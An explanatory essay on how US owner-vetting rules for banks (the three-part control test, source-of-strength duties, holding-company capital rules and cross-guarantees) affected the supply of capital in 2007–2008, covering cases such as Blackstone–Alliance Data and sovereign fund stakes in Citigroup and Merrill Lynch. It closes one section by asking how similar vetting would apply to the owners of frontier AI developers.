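# What vetting owners costs a firm that needs capital: banks in 2008 and frontier AI developers

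## How approval of owners can reduce the supply of capital

Owner vetting is a legal requirement that a regulator approve a person or company before it gains control of a firm. Governments apply it to firms whose failure would hurt people with no say in running them, and banks are the standard case. In the United States, a company must get approval from the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, before it takes control of a bank, and it takes on lasting duties once approved. Investors who dislike the procedure or the duties can put their money elsewhere. In 2007 and 2008, US banks were losing money fast and needed new shareholders, but private investment funds with large sums to spend mostly avoided taking control of them. It is hard to tell how much of that reluctance the law caused, because the banks' existing shareholders had their own reasons not to want new shares sold.

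### What owner vetting is for

A bank's owners can do damage that falls mostly on other people. They can lend depositors' money to their own businesses, or take large risks knowing that a public insurer backs the deposits. A congressional report blamed fraud and insider abuse for the vast majority of the 101 US bank failures between 1960 and 1977, according to *Private-Equity-Backed Acquisitions of Failed Banks, 2008–2013* (French, Hamm and colleagues, 2021). That study comes from staff of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and sells off failed banks. In response to such abuse, Congress passed the Change in Bank Control Act in 1978. Under the Act, anyone who plans to take control of a bank, acting alone or with others, must notify the bank's regulator, which generally has 60 days to object.

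The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 covers companies that control banks. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Statement on Equity Investments in Banks and Bank Holding Companies* of September 2008 gives two purposes for the Act. The first is to ensure that a controlling company has the money, competence and integrity to run a bank safely. A company that profits from control must also be ready to put in more money and management when the bank is in trouble, a duty known as source of strength. The second purpose is to keep banking separate from commerce. A property developer that controlled a bank could steer the bank's loans towards its own projects, and would have this conflict of interest however competent it was.

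The regulator tries to screen out owners who are unfit, conflicted or financially weak. The *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956*, as amended, requires the Federal Reserve to weigh factors that include competition, the buyer's financial and managerial resources, the integrity of its officers and main shareholders, its record against money laundering, and the risk to the financial system. The Federal Reserve must also reject a buyer that does not give adequate assurances that it will supply information on its operations.

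Other countries do much the same. Global standards published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks) call for bank supervisors to judge the suitability of major shareholders, the source of their money and their ability to provide more of it later. The standards also call for supervisors to have the power to reject a change of ownership, or to reverse one made without the necessary approval. Article 23 of the European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) requires authorities to assess the buyer and the financial soundness of the purchase. The ECB's *Guide on qualifying holding procedures*, written for buyers of large stakes in European banks, gives public confidence as a further reason for vetting, since that confidence depends on people knowing that bank owners meet minimum requirements. If that is right, vetting may bring in some money from depositors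 and lenders even as it puts off some would-be owners.

### The three-part control test

A vetting rule needs a definition of control, meaning the degree of ownership or influence at which the rule applies. Under the Bank Holding Company Act a company controls a bank if any one of three things is true:

- it owns, or can vote, 25 percent or more of any class of the bank's voting shares;
- it controls, by whatever means, the election of a majority of the bank's directors;
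- the Federal Reserve finds, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, that it has a controlling influence over the bank's management or policies.

A company that meets the test is a bank holding company. The Federal Reserve then supervises it and limits its other business.

The first part of the test applies to "any class" of voting shares, and a bank can issue several. A company with 30 percent of a small class therefore has control, even if that class carries little of the total vote.

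The first two parts of the test set clear thresholds. They were the whole test in 1956, when the Act covered only companies with two or more banks. Congress added the third part in 1970 because, as the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) recounts, a company could keep its investment just short of both thresholds and still direct the bank. As a result, an investor with 24 percent of the votes can no longer tell from its shareholding alone whether it legally controls the bank.

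Under the Act, a company with less than 5 percent of every class of voting shares is presumed not to have control. Between 5 and 25 percent, the answer depends on the facts, and the regulator must make the case for control. *Lowering the Cost of Bank Recapitalization* (Coates and Scharfstein, 2009) describes 5 percent as the point at which the Federal Reserve presumed that control existed, but the statute contains no such presumption.

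An investor can have a controlling influence over a bank without getting its way on every decision. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank" was enough. The Federal Reserve looks at the size of the investor's stake, whether a larger shareholder could resist it, how many directors it has placed on the board, what its contracts stop management from doing, and how much other business it does with the bank. According to the same document, investors with stakes below 25 percent often find it difficult to work out in advance whether their influence would count as controlling.

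Whether an investor counts as controlling a bank matters a great deal, because the investor's duties do not grow gradually with its stake. A company with 24.9 percent of the votes and no controlling influence is not a bank holding company. One more purchase of shares can subject it all at once to examinations, regular financial reports, capital requirements and limits on its other business.

### Voting and nonvoting equity

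Equity is the owners' claim on what remains after a firm has paid its debts. Most shares carry a claim on profits and a vote for directors. Nonvoting equity carries only the claim, so a firm can take an investor's money while giving up less say over how to use it.

Suppose a bank has 100 shares with equal claims on its profits, and 50 of them have voting rights. An investor who buys 10 voting and 30 nonvoting shares gets 20 percent of the votes, which is below the first threshold of the control test, and 40 percent of the profits.

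The Act has no explicit limit on nonvoting shares, and their holders cannot choose directors, but the Federal Reserve has long considered the whole stake when judging whether such an investor controls the bank. An investor with that much at risk has good reason to press its views. Managers have reasons to listen, because they may need to sell it more shares later, and a large shareholder who sells out in anger sends a bad signal to the market. Under a 1982 guideline, nonvoting stakes above 25 percent of a bank's total equity generally raised a control question, and the stake in the example would have exceeded that limit. The September 2008 statement relaxed this approach for investors with few votes.

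### Bank capital and the losses of 2007 and 2008

The Federal Reserve's *What is the difference between a bank’s liquidity and its capital?* defines capital as the difference between a firm's assets and its liabilities, a cushion that absorbs losses. It is not the cash in a bank's vault. A bank with $100 of loans and securities, and $92 of deposits and other debts, has $8 of capital. If it loses $5 on its loans, it has $3 of capital left, while a loss of $9 would leave it owing more than it owns. Regulators set minimum levels for this cushion, which also supports public confidence in the bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

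A bank whose capital has shrunk can either sell new shares or cut back by making fewer loans and selling assets. Cutting back hurts borrowers and, when many banks do it at once, the wider economy. That is why the supply of new bank shareholders became a public concern in 2007.

The losses came in waves. By the count in the BIS's *The financial sector under stress*, a chapter of its annual report on 2008 and early 2009, large international banks announced the following:

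| Period | Announced losses (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2007 | 206.0 |
| First half of 2008 | 296.0 |
| Second half of 2008 | 435.8 |
| First quarter of 2009 | 93.7 |

At first, banks' losses came mainly from securities, many of them tied to risky US mortgages, and observers thought the losses were confined to those securities. By late 2008 the largest source of losses was provisions, the money banks set aside for loans they expect to go bad. Pre-tax profits at nine major US banks fell from 1.71 percent of assets in 2006 to 0.36 percent in 2008. One in three US banks lost money in the last quarter of 2008.

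At first, banks covered the gap by selling shares in public markets or making deals with private investors and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). As losses mounted, the BIS found, these sources became "increasingly expensive or unavailable", and governments supplied capital. Investors also wanted banks to hold more capital than before. Major US banks ended 2008 with a somewhat higher ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets than in 2006, but investors still considered their capital thin.

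### Four ways vetting can cost a firm money

Vetting owners can reduce the capital a firm raises in four ways. The regulator may refuse an investor. The investor may withdraw to avoid the duties that come with control. It may buy a smaller stake than it wanted. Or it may pay less for its stake to make up for delay and lost influence.

Approval reduces the supply of capital most visibly when a regulator refuses a buyer, which is partly what approval is for. French and colleagues list the features of unsuccessful proposals to buy failed banks in the years after 2008: growth plans with unsupported projections, managers who had never handled problem loans, money that investors had not firmly committed, and ownership structures too convoluted to accept. When a regulator refuses such a buyer, the seller loses a bid, but the insurer may avoid a second failure. The real loss comes from refusing good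 owners by mistake, and nobody can know how many there are because they never get to run the bank.

Investors who decide against applying are harder to count than those who are refused, because they leave nothing in the regulator's files. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a vetting rule keeps out little capital. In 2008 the investors at issue were chiefly private equity funds, which pool investors' money for a fixed period and buy stakes in companies to sell later at a profit. These funds typically control several companies outside finance, which a bank holding company may not do. French and colleagues observe that private equity firms were also typically neither set up nor willing to put more money into a troubled bank. Coates and Scharfstein concluded that a large source of private capital was "legally blocked" from rescuing the banks. That is a fair description of control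 but not of all investment, because funds could and did buy minority stakes.

According to French and colleagues, the vast majority of private equity investments in banks were for 24.9 percent or less, and some funds arranged their purchases specifically to avoid filing the notice required by the 1978 Act, which would have included extensive information about themselves. If a bank would sell half its shares for $1 billion, an investor who stops at 24.9 percent provides just under $500 million at the same price, and the bank has to find a second investor for the rest. If it finds one, it loses only time. But the regulator may see two investors who arrive together as a single group, which would raise the question of control again.

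Waiting for approval also exposes an investor to a fall in the share price. The Federal Reserve has 91 days to decide on an application, after which the law treats it as approved, but that period begins only when the application is complete. A three-month wait is a nuisance in a calm market, but according to figures in Coates and Scharfstein, the stock market value of the four largest US bank holding companies fell from about $580 billion at the end of September 2008 to $238 billion at the end of January 2009. An investor who agreed a price at the start of such a period and paid at the end would have wanted a steep discount or the right to withdraw. The Federal Reserve can skip the usual notice and hearing to prevent a bank's probable failure, but a bank that is merely short of capital has a weaker case for this exception.

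Losing influence also lowers the price an investor will pay. An investor in a troubled bank usually wants a board seat or two, or a contractual right to block rash decisions by management, but these rights suggest a controlling influence. The investor gives them up to avoid being treated as controlling the bank, and the shares are worth less to it without them. Nobody seems to know how much less, and neither Coates and Scharfstein nor French and colleagues estimate the discount. Investors and banks do behave as though clear rules have value. When the Federal Reserve proposed clearer control rules in 2019, some commenters expected them to help banks raise capital faster. Others objected that looser thresholds would let companies gain influence over banks without the supervision that should go with it.

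A shortage of capital does not prove that vetting deterred investors, because a bank that may be insolvent would sell few shares under any vetting rule. Much of the benefit of new equity would go to its existing creditors, whose claims come before those of shareholders. New investors will therefore pay only a low price, which existing shareholders are reluctant to accept. Economists call this problem debt overhang. Coates and Scharfstein wanted the control rules relaxed, but they gave debt overhang as the reason US bank holding companies had issued so little new equity, and thought the prospect of a government rescue made the reluctance worse.

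### Why the question arises for frontier AI developers

The case for vetting the owners of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, resembles the case for vetting bank owners, since a reckless or conflicted owner could cause harm well beyond the firm. These developers also need far more outside capital than the banks that private equity bought, so a rule that deterred even a modest share of investors could deprive them of a lot of funding. But they already raise most of that capital by selling stakes with few votes attached, and a rule that counted only votes might barely affect it. Some of their largest shareholders also supply them with chips, cloud computing or finance. The Federal Reserve has traditionally held that a major supplier, customer or lender can influence a bank by threatening to end the relationship, especially if it also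 owns a sizeable block of voting shares. Whoever writes a control test for AI developers will have to decide whether to count money and supply contracts as well as votes, and a broader test will cover more of the developers' present funding.

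## What a bank's controlling owner had to accept

A private equity fund that wanted to control a US bank could usually accept a wait of a few months for the Federal Reserve's decision. The obligations that began after approval were much harder to accept, especially the limits on the fund's other business and the duty to support the bank if it got into trouble.

Some funds accepted these terms. According to *Private Equity Investment In Banking Institutions* (2008), a guide for investors by the law firm Goodwin Procter, banking veterans ran most of these funds, and firms with holdings in many industries tended to stay away. The specialist funds needed the same approval as other investors, but they owned little besides banks and so had little to give up. This suggests that the duties did more than the approval procedure to keep diversified funds out, although former bankers probably found the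 application easier too, which weakens the comparison. John Eggemeyer, a founder of the specialist fund manager Castle Creek Capital, still complained in American Banker's *Match Game* that even a simple recapitalization went to Washington for review because private equity was involved.

### Supervision, capital and borrowing

If a management company controls a fund that controls a bank, both the company and the fund become bank holding companies and are supervised as such. The Bank Holding Company Act does not cover individuals, so it does not apply to the people who own the management company or to any unconnected funds they run. Some managers therefore made the bank investment through a separate fund, an arrangement called a silo structure.

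The capital rules conflicted more directly with the way private equity makes money. A bank holding company with $500 million or more in assets had to meet capital requirements on its consolidated accounts, which combine the parent with everything it controls. Core capital had to be at least 4 percent of average assets, and generally at least 5 percent, as the bank lawyer Weinstock explained in *Private Equity Investments in Financial Institutions* (2009). Consolidated accounts stop a parent from creating capital by borrowing. Suppose a parent borrows $60 million, raises $40 million from its own shareholders and buys $100 million of new shares in its bank. The bank has $100 million more capital, but the group has only $40 million more, because the parent owes the other $60 million.

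Private equity funds borrow heavily to buy companies. In May 2007, a fund run by Blackstone, a large private equity firm, agreed to buy Alliance Data Systems, a marketing and payments company that owned a credit card bank. The fund planned to invest $1.8 billion and borrow $6.6 billion, according to the Delaware court opinion in *Alliance Data Systems Corporation v. Blackstone Capital Partners V L.P.* (Strine, 2009). That is about $3.70 of debt for each dollar of its own money.

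The Federal Reserve dislikes this kind of borrowing at a bank's parent. Repaying the debt can drain the bank's earnings, and a parent deep in debt has little left to help the bank. The Federal Reserve is more lenient with small banks, whose buyers often have to borrow, but it still sets tight limits. Under the current *Small Bank Holding Company and Savings and Loan Holding Company Policy Statement* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a buyer may borrow no more than 75 percent of the price. The Federal Reserve also expects the parent to pay no dividends while its debt exceeds its equity, and to cut that debt to 30 percent of equity within 12 years. Most private equity funds want to sell a company well before then.

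### Limits on other business and on dealings with affiliates

A bank's controlling owner could not engage in most business outside finance. A fund that controlled a hospital chain and a software company would generally have had to sell both to keep a bank. Private equity funds exist to own such companies, so a discount on the bank's shares could hardly make up for losing them.

The ban had exceptions. From 1999, a company that qualified as a "financial holding company" could also own insurers and securities firms and do merchant banking or venture capital, according to *Loss Sharing Rules for Bank Holding Companies*, a study by two FDIC staff members (Bradley and Jones, 2007). But in *FDIC's New Guidance on Private Equity Investment in Banks*, a law firm's note to clients, Peck, Young and Ouimette (2009) still expected funds that invested in technology or industrial companies to have difficulty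 getting approval.

The ban also mattered when GMAC, a lender part-owned by the carmaker General Motors, applied to become a bank holding company in late 2008. Its majority owner was Cerberus, a private equity firm. According to Weinstock, Cerberus agreed to distribute shares to its own investors until it held less than 14.9 percent of the votes and 33 percent of the total equity. General Motors agreed to cut its stake below 10 percent and put the rest of its shares in a blind trust, which would sell them within three years. These changes took no money out of GMAC, because the shares only changed hands, but GMAC lost a majority owner that might have invested more.

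The law also limited a bank's dealings with its affiliates, meaning the companies that control it and any others they control. If a fund controlled a bank, the fund's other companies were therefore affiliates. Transactions had to be on terms that unrelated parties would agree to, and some types could not exceed a set share of the bank's capital. Under Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act, a bank that lent to an affiliate outside banking had to take collateral worth at least as much as the loan. French and colleagues describe these rules as firewalls between an insured bank and the risks of its affiliates. The rules probably deterred few honest buyers, because a fund that wanted a bank for its profits could do without loans from it. It would still have to check for forbidden transactions across all its companies.

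### Source of strength, from policy to statute

The Federal Reserve first used the source-of-strength duty as a test for applicants. From the 1960s, it refused to let a holding company buy a bank unless the company had enough money and management skill to support the bank. In 1978, the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Reserve's power to reject applicants on these grounds.

In the 1980s the Federal Reserve extended the duty to companies it had already approved. It wrote the principle into its rules in 1984, and in April 1987 it announced that a holding company should stand ready to use its available resources to support a troubled bank. A company that refused would generally be engaging in an unsafe practice, breaking the rules, or both. In 1989 the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, Manuel Johnson, argued that a holding company should support its bank "even at the expense of holding company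 creditors and non-bank business."

MCorp, a Texas holding company with 25 banks, tested this claim. Its banks were losing heavily on property and energy loans, and in October 1988 the Federal Reserve began proceedings to make MCorp use all its available assets to recapitalize them. MCorp did not comply. In March 1989, regulators closed 20 of the banks and MCorp went into bankruptcy, where it asked the courts to stop the Federal Reserve's proceedings.

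In *MCorp Financial, Inc. v. Board of Governors Federal Reserve System* (1990), a federal appeals court sided with MCorp. Judge Davis reasoned that the Bank Holding Company Act let the Federal Reserve consider a company's finances when it applied for approval, but not order it to transfer money afterwards. Davis also rejected the Federal Reserve's argument that its general power to stop unsafe practices allowed such an order, because a forced transfer would waste the holding company's assets and violate its duty to its own shareholders. Congress had regulated dealings between banks and their parent companies in detail without ever requiring the parents to put in capital. But Davis added in a footnote that the Federal Reserve could possibly make a promise of support a condition of approval.

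The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 1991, deciding that the lower courts had no jurisdiction to hear the case, and the appeals court dismissed it in *MCorp Financial, Inc. v. Board of Governors Federal Reserve System* (1992). The Federal Reserve then dropped its charges, stating that MCorp had put $17 million into its banks. No court had settled whether the Federal Reserve could force a parent company to pay.

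Congress meanwhile took a more limited approach in a 1991 law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*, a bank that falls below its required capital must give its regulator a plan to restore it. The regulator may not accept the plan unless every company that controls the bank guarantees that the bank will comply. The guarantee runs until the bank has had adequate capital, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. The controlling companies' combined liability cannot exceed the smaller of two amounts:

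- 5 percent of the bank's total assets when it became undercapitalized;
- the amount needed to bring the bank up to its capital standards.

Shareholders who do not control the bank owe nothing under this rule.

According to Bradley and Jones, the 1991 law might have ended unlimited liability by setting a cap, or it might have strengthened the Federal Reserve's policy by putting a weak version of it into statute. The Federal Reserve held in 1992 that the cap did not limit its policy, and it still held this in 2007, when nobody had yet tested the guarantee. A 1999 law restricted the policy in one respect, by barring the Federal Reserve from drawing on a holding company's insurance or securities business if that business's regulator advised that this would seriously harm the business. A private equity fund thinking of buying a bank in 2008 therefore faced a liability whose size its lawyers could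 not state with confidence.

Source of strength became a statutory duty only with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, so the statute cannot explain what investors did in 2008. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o–1* (2010) requires regulators to impose the duty on bank holding companies and on any other company that controls an insured bank. It defines source of strength as the company's ability to give the bank financial assistance when the bank is in distress, and sets no maximum amount.

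### What a $500 million investment could cost

Suppose a fund puts $500 million into a bank, and loan losses then leave the bank $800 million short of its required capital. If the bank has $14 billion of assets at that point, the 1991 guarantee is capped at five percent of those assets, or $700 million, because that is less than the shortfall.

| The fund's position | Already invested | Further money regulators may seek | Total at risk |
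|---|---|---|---|
| Passive minority holder | $500 million | None | $500 million |
| Controlling owner that gives the 1991 guarantee | $500 million | Up to $700 million | $1.2 billion |
| Controlling owner asked to cover the whole shortfall under the Federal Reserve's policy | $500 million | $800 million | $1.3 billion |

Before 2010, a controlling owner that had made no promises could probably refuse to pay. The 1991 law made the owner's guarantee a condition for accepting the bank's plan, but did not directly order the owner to give one. If the bank had no acceptable plan, the regulator could make it sell new voting shares or merge with another bank. The regulator could also make the owner sell the bank, or require a parent holding company to get the Federal Reserve's consent before paying dividends. The owner might lose its whole $500 million, but none of these measures would take another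 $800 million from it. The Federal Reserve could still claim the money under its own policy, and after MCorp neither side could be sure of winning.

An owner that had promised support in writing to get approval was in a weaker position. In a footnote, Davis cited a 1981 decision in which the same appeals court accepted such conditions for owners of savings and loan associations, which are banks that specialize in home loans. Regulators therefore had good reason to ask for the promise before they approved a buyer, when they could still withhold approval without it.

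The duty can cost an owner less than the sum it pays in. Suppose the fund owns all the bank's shares. If the bank would be worth $1 billion after a rescue, the fund would want to put in the $800 million anyway. If it would be worth only $600 million, the fund would lose a further $200 million by rescuing it. If the chance of that loss is 10 percent and the duty costs nothing otherwise, the expected cost is $20 million, or 4 percent of the original investment. A lower purchase price could compensate the fund for that.

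But this calculation leaves out the cost of having $800 million available. To meet a sudden demand, a private equity fund would have to keep cash in reserve, borrow, or sell a company in a hurry, perhaps during a financial crisis.

### Blackstone and the credit card bank

Blackstone's attempt to buy Alliance Data shows how one fund responded to a demand for this kind of support. Blackstone needed approval from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. Credit card banks had somewhat different ownership rules from ordinary commercial banks, so the dispute was over the OCC's conditions, not the Federal Reserve's policy.

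Blackstone filed its notice in late June 2007. Almost five months later the OCC replied that it wanted "an unlimited source of strength commitment," under which Blackstone would supply whatever the bank needed to meet its capital and liquidity requirements. Blackstone objected but kept negotiating, so the wait alone had not made it give up.

In January 2008 the OCC reduced its demand. Under the new terms, Alliance Data and the company that Blackstone had set up to buy it would provide a $400 million credit facility for the bank. Blackstone would have to provide another $400 million only if they failed to set up or maintain that facility. Blackstone thought it would also have to pay if the bank used up the first $400 million. The OCC wanted signatures from Blackstone's parent company and a dozen of its affiliates.

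Alliance Data then offered to cut its price by $400 million, enough to pay for the first facility. The purchasing company offered to pledge that sum in safe securities, but the OCC still insisted that Blackstone provide a backup. Blackstone refused, and on April 18, 2008, the purchasing company moved to end the deal.

Strine's account of Blackstone's business explains why the firm resisted even a backup commitment. Blackstone ran a series of funds, each with its own investors and its own dates for returning their money. Each fund held its companies through separate legal entities, so that one company's failure would not damage the others. A promise from the whole firm would have undone this separation, because one fund's investors could have found their money supporting a bank that another fund owned. And a fund due to make its final payout in three years could not sensibly promise to support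 a bank for longer than that.

Alliance Data had apparently given the OCC an unlimited commitment before Blackstone made its offer, which was more than the OCC finally asked of Blackstone. Alliance Data was a permanent company that already ran the bank, so this is good evidence that the duty was a particular problem for private equity.

Alliance Data explained the failure differently. It claimed that Blackstone had lost interest when debt markets turned and its lenders pressed it to drop the purchase, and that the OCC's final terms would have cost Blackstone almost nothing. Blackstone itself had shown the OCC projections in which the bank never needed the backup, even under the most pessimistic assumptions. The court did not rule on Blackstone's motive. Strine dismissed the case because Blackstone had never signed the merger agreement and the purchasing company had not promised to make Blackstone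 accept the OCC's terms. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in *Alliance Data Systems Corp. v. Blackstone Capital Partners* (2009). Falling markets may well have made Blackstone less willing to compromise. Still, the OCC let a $7.8 billion sale fail rather than do without the backup, which suggests that it did not regard the commitment as a formality.

Peck and colleagues noted that the private equity industry also complained that source of strength creates uncertain "stand-by obligations" for a firm's funds. They were writing about an FDIC proposal, later dropped, to ask for such support from private buyers of failed banks.

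### The cross-guarantee

A company that controlled two insured banks also faced the risk that the FDIC could charge one for the cost of the other's failure. The FDIC has had this power since August 1989, when Congress wanted to stop holding companies from gathering their losses in one bank, letting it fail at the FDIC's expense and keeping the healthy banks.

The FDIC had already tried to use contracts to make banks cover its losses on their failed affiliates. In March 1988 it lent $1 billion to the two main banks of First RepublicBank, a holding company, on condition that their affiliated banks guaranteed the loan. The lead bank became insolvent that July, the FDIC called in the guarantees, and all the remaining banks in the group failed. Other holding companies, including MCorp, then refused to sign similar agreements. The 1989 law gave the FDIC the power to charge affiliated banks without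 their consent.

Maine National Bank was healthy in early 1991, with an estimated net worth of about $65 million. Its affiliate, the Bank of New England, then failed. The FDIC expected the failure to cost it more than $1 billion and charged Maine National the full amount. Regulators closed Maine National because it could not pay. Maine National argued that the government had taken private property without compensation, but the courts upheld the charge after five years of litigation.

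By 2007 the FDIC had imposed such charges in only 11 cases, according to Bradley and Jones. It charged about $1.7 billion and collected $652.6 million. It also used the threat of a charge to attract capital, obtaining more than $700 million in capital commitments in 24 cases where it waived a bank's actual or possible liability to help a sale or recapitalization go through. The liability can deter investors, but a regulator that is free to waive it can also use it to attract them.

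The cross-guarantee had a firmer legal basis than the source-of-strength doctrine, but it covered fewer assets. The FDIC could charge only a fund's other insured banks, not its industrial companies or the fund itself. The guarantee posed no risk to a fund that owned one bank, but a fund that planned to buy several troubled banks had to accept that one failure could wipe out its investment in all of them.

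### Should the controlling owner bear the losses?

The Federal Reserve argued in its September 2008 statement that a company that takes the gains of control should also bear the losses, because otherwise it has a reason to gamble at taxpayers' expense. Minority investors want to limit their losses to what they invested, and the law allows this if they also limit their influence.

To illustrate this argument, suppose the owner in the earlier example can make the bank take a bet with an even chance of gaining $800 million or losing $1.3 billion. If the owner can lose only its $500 million, it gains an average of $150 million from the bet, and others bear the remaining $800 million of any loss. If the owner must cover the whole loss, it loses an average of $250 million and has good reason to refuse the bet.

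Some evidence suggests that holding companies do support their banks. Bradley and Jones cite a 2004 study by Adam Ashcraft, which found that troubled banks in groups with several banks were more likely than other banks to receive capital from their parents, and recovered faster. The study does not show how much of this support came from the legal duty, and a parent may rescue a bank simply because it is worth saving.

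Critics of the policy replied that shareholders in other companies can lose only what they invest, and that removing this protection makes it harder for banks to attract capital. The duty protects the insurer only if the owner has money to spare, but wealthy buyers with many other investments have the most to lose by accepting it.

The Federal Reserve's argument is also weaker for owners who barely meet the legal test of control. A company with 30 percent of a bank's shares receives roughly 30 percent of the profits, and the other shareholders can outvote it. But if it is the only controlling company, the 1991 law requires it to guarantee the bank's whole capital plan, up to the cap. Goodwin Procter warned that legal control could make investors responsible for a bank they had no practical power to run. Such an investor was safer staying below 25 percent.

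## Stakes kept below the control line in 2007 and early 2008

In the first months of the crisis, many investors put money into US banks without taking control. In *Sovereign wealth funds*, Alvarez (2008), the Federal Reserve's general counsel, reports that US banking organizations raised about $100 billion between August 2007 and April 2008. Over the same months, sovereign wealth funds put more than $30 billion into US financial firms, always for less than 10 percent of the votes and often for less than 5 percent.

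Only about $17 billion of the sovereign funds' money went to commercial banking groups. Three investments in Citigroup, one of the largest US bank holding companies, total almost exactly that amount, so other commercial banks got little or nothing from these funds. Most of the rest went to two investment banks, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

### The sovereign funds' terms

In November 2007, Abu Dhabi's state fund agreed to invest in Citigroup, which published the terms in *Citi to Sell $7.5 Billion of Equity Units to the Abu Dhabi* (2007). In December, China Investment Corporation (CIC), a three-month-old fund, bought a stake in Morgan Stanley. FinanceAsia and Xinhua's *CIC gives reference price for MS share purchase* (2007) reported the terms. Merrill Lynch sold shares to Temasek, one of Singapore's two state funds, and published the conditions in *Temasek Holdings — Select Investment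 Terms* (2007). Reuters' *Merrill shores up capital by as much as $7.5b* (2007) reported that the price was more than 13 percent below the market.

In January 2008, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch each sold preferred shares, which rank ahead of common shares, to a mix of buyers. Singapore's other fund, GIC, bought more than half of Citigroup's $12.5 billion offering (GIC, 2008). Those shares paid 7 percent a year, according to Investment Executive. The buyers of Merrill Lynch's $6.6 billion offering included Korean and Kuwaiti state funds (Merrill Lynch, 2008). Reuters' *Kuwait to invest $5bn in Citi, Merrill* (2008) reported how Kuwait divided its $5 billion between the two banks.

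| Investor and firm | Announced | Amount (US$ billion) | Share of equity | Yearly payment or discount | Conversion to common shares | Votes and board rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi in Citigroup | Nov 26, 2007 | 7.5 | 4.9% at most | 11% | Compulsory in 2010–11, at $31.83–37.24 | No director or role in governance |
| GIC in Citigroup | Jan 15, 2008 | 6.88 | About 4% if converted | 7% | Optional, at $26.35 | No director |
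| Kuwait in Citigroup | Jan 15, 2008 | 3.0 | Under 5% | 7% | In the same sale as GIC | Passive |
| Temasek in Merrill Lynch | Dec 24, 2007 | 4.4 | Under 10% | More than 13% below market | Common shares from the start, at $48 | Votes, but no board right in the published terms |
| Korea in Merrill Lynch | Jan 15, 2008 | Part of a 6.6 sale | 9.9% at most | 9% | Compulsory after 2¾ years, at $52.40–61.31 | No votes before conversion, no role in governance |
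| Kuwait in Merrill Lynch | Jan 15, 2008 | 2.0 of the same sale | 9.9% at most | 9% | Same as Korea | Same as Korea |
| CIC in Morgan Stanley | Dec 19, 2007 | 5.0 | 9.9% at most | 9% | Compulsory in August 2010, at $48.07–57.68 | No role in management |

China Law & Practice's *China Investment Corporation* (2008) put CIC's purchase somewhat higher, at $5.6 billion.

Four of the seven investments were mandatory convertibles, which pay a fixed income for a few years and then turn into common shares whether or not the holder wants them. Each Merrill Lynch preferred share cost $100,000. It would become 1,908 common shares if their price was below $52.40 at conversion, and 1,631 if the price was above $61.31. If Merrill's shares had fallen to $20 by then, the buyer would have had about $38,000 of stock and up to $24,750 in dividends.

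GIC's preferred shares in Citigroup were safer because GIC did not have to convert them. It could keep the 7 percent payment and a claim that ranked ahead of those of common shareholders.

### Why the stakes stopped below 5 or 10 percent

Bank law is a plausible reason in Citigroup's case. The Bank Holding Company Act presumed that an investor with less than 5 percent did not have control, and the Change in Bank Control Act generally required advance approval for stakes of 10 percent or more. Alvarez told the Senate that most sovereign funds had arranged their investments to avoid review under either law.

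The Federal Reserve applies the Bank Holding Company Act to foreign governments' investment funds, but not to the governments themselves, because they are not "companies". If a sovereign fund gained control of a US bank, the limits on the bank's dealings with affiliates would also cover companies that the same government controlled through its other funds, which would have been inconvenient for a state with large industrial holdings.

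Still, Abu Dhabi and GIC could each have bought nearly twice as much of Citigroup without reaching the 10 percent threshold. GIC gave its reason for holding less in September 2009, after an exchange of securities had lifted its stake above 9 percent. Within 11 days it sold enough shares to get back below 5 percent, the level that GIC (2009) said reflected its wish to be a portfolio investor. The sale also locked in a profit, so that wish may not have been the only motive.

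Foreign-investment review is a likelier reason than the Bank Holding Company Act for investors in Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley to have stayed below 10 percent, because neither firm was a bank holding company at the time. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can examine purchases that give a foreign buyer control of a US business, and it examines buyers owned by foreign governments more closely. Its rules exempted stakes of 10 percent or less held only as an investment. US antitrust law, which requires advance notice of large share purchases, had a similar exemption. Temasek later received antitrust clearance to increase its stake in Merrill, according to AsianInvestor's *Temasek gets US antitrust approval to raise Merrill stake*.

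The funds also had political reasons to look harmless. In February, Petrou (2008) urged that regulators approve in advance every investment in a financial firm above a potential control threshold, and argued that the usual fears about commercial companies owning banks applied far more strongly to states. CIC had already described its Morgan Stanley investment as "a long term, passive financial investment", according to Xinhua's *China Investment Co to invest $5b in Morgan Stanley* (2007).

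But some American investors, who faced no foreign-investment review, accepted the same limits. New Jersey's state investment division and the fund manager T. Rowe Price bought Merrill Lynch's preferred shares on the same terms as Korea and Kuwait. All of them agreed to stay at or below 9.9 percent and, for two years, not to propose a takeover or seek to influence the company. Such promises protect a firm's managers from a powerful new shareholder, so Merrill Lynch would have had reason to ask for them even under a looser vetting rule.

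### TPG and Corsair

Private equity firms wanted more say than the sovereign funds. In April 2008, Washington Mutual, the largest US savings and loan association, raised about $7 billion from a group led by the private equity firm TPG. TPG contributed $2 billion, according to The New York Sun's *Washington Mutual Gets $7B Bailout From Investor Group*. AP (2008) reported shortly before the announcement that TPG would hold less than 25 percent. A separate law covers companies that control savings associations, but Alvarez described its thresholds as nearly identical to those for banks.

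Washington Mutual's *Form 8-K* (2008), a filing with the securities regulator, sets out what TPG received:

- the right to nominate one director and one observer to the board;
- a price of $8.75 a share, with compensation if the company sold more than $500 million of stock for less within 18 months;
- warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price, covering one further share for every four it bought;
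- about $50 million towards its expenses.

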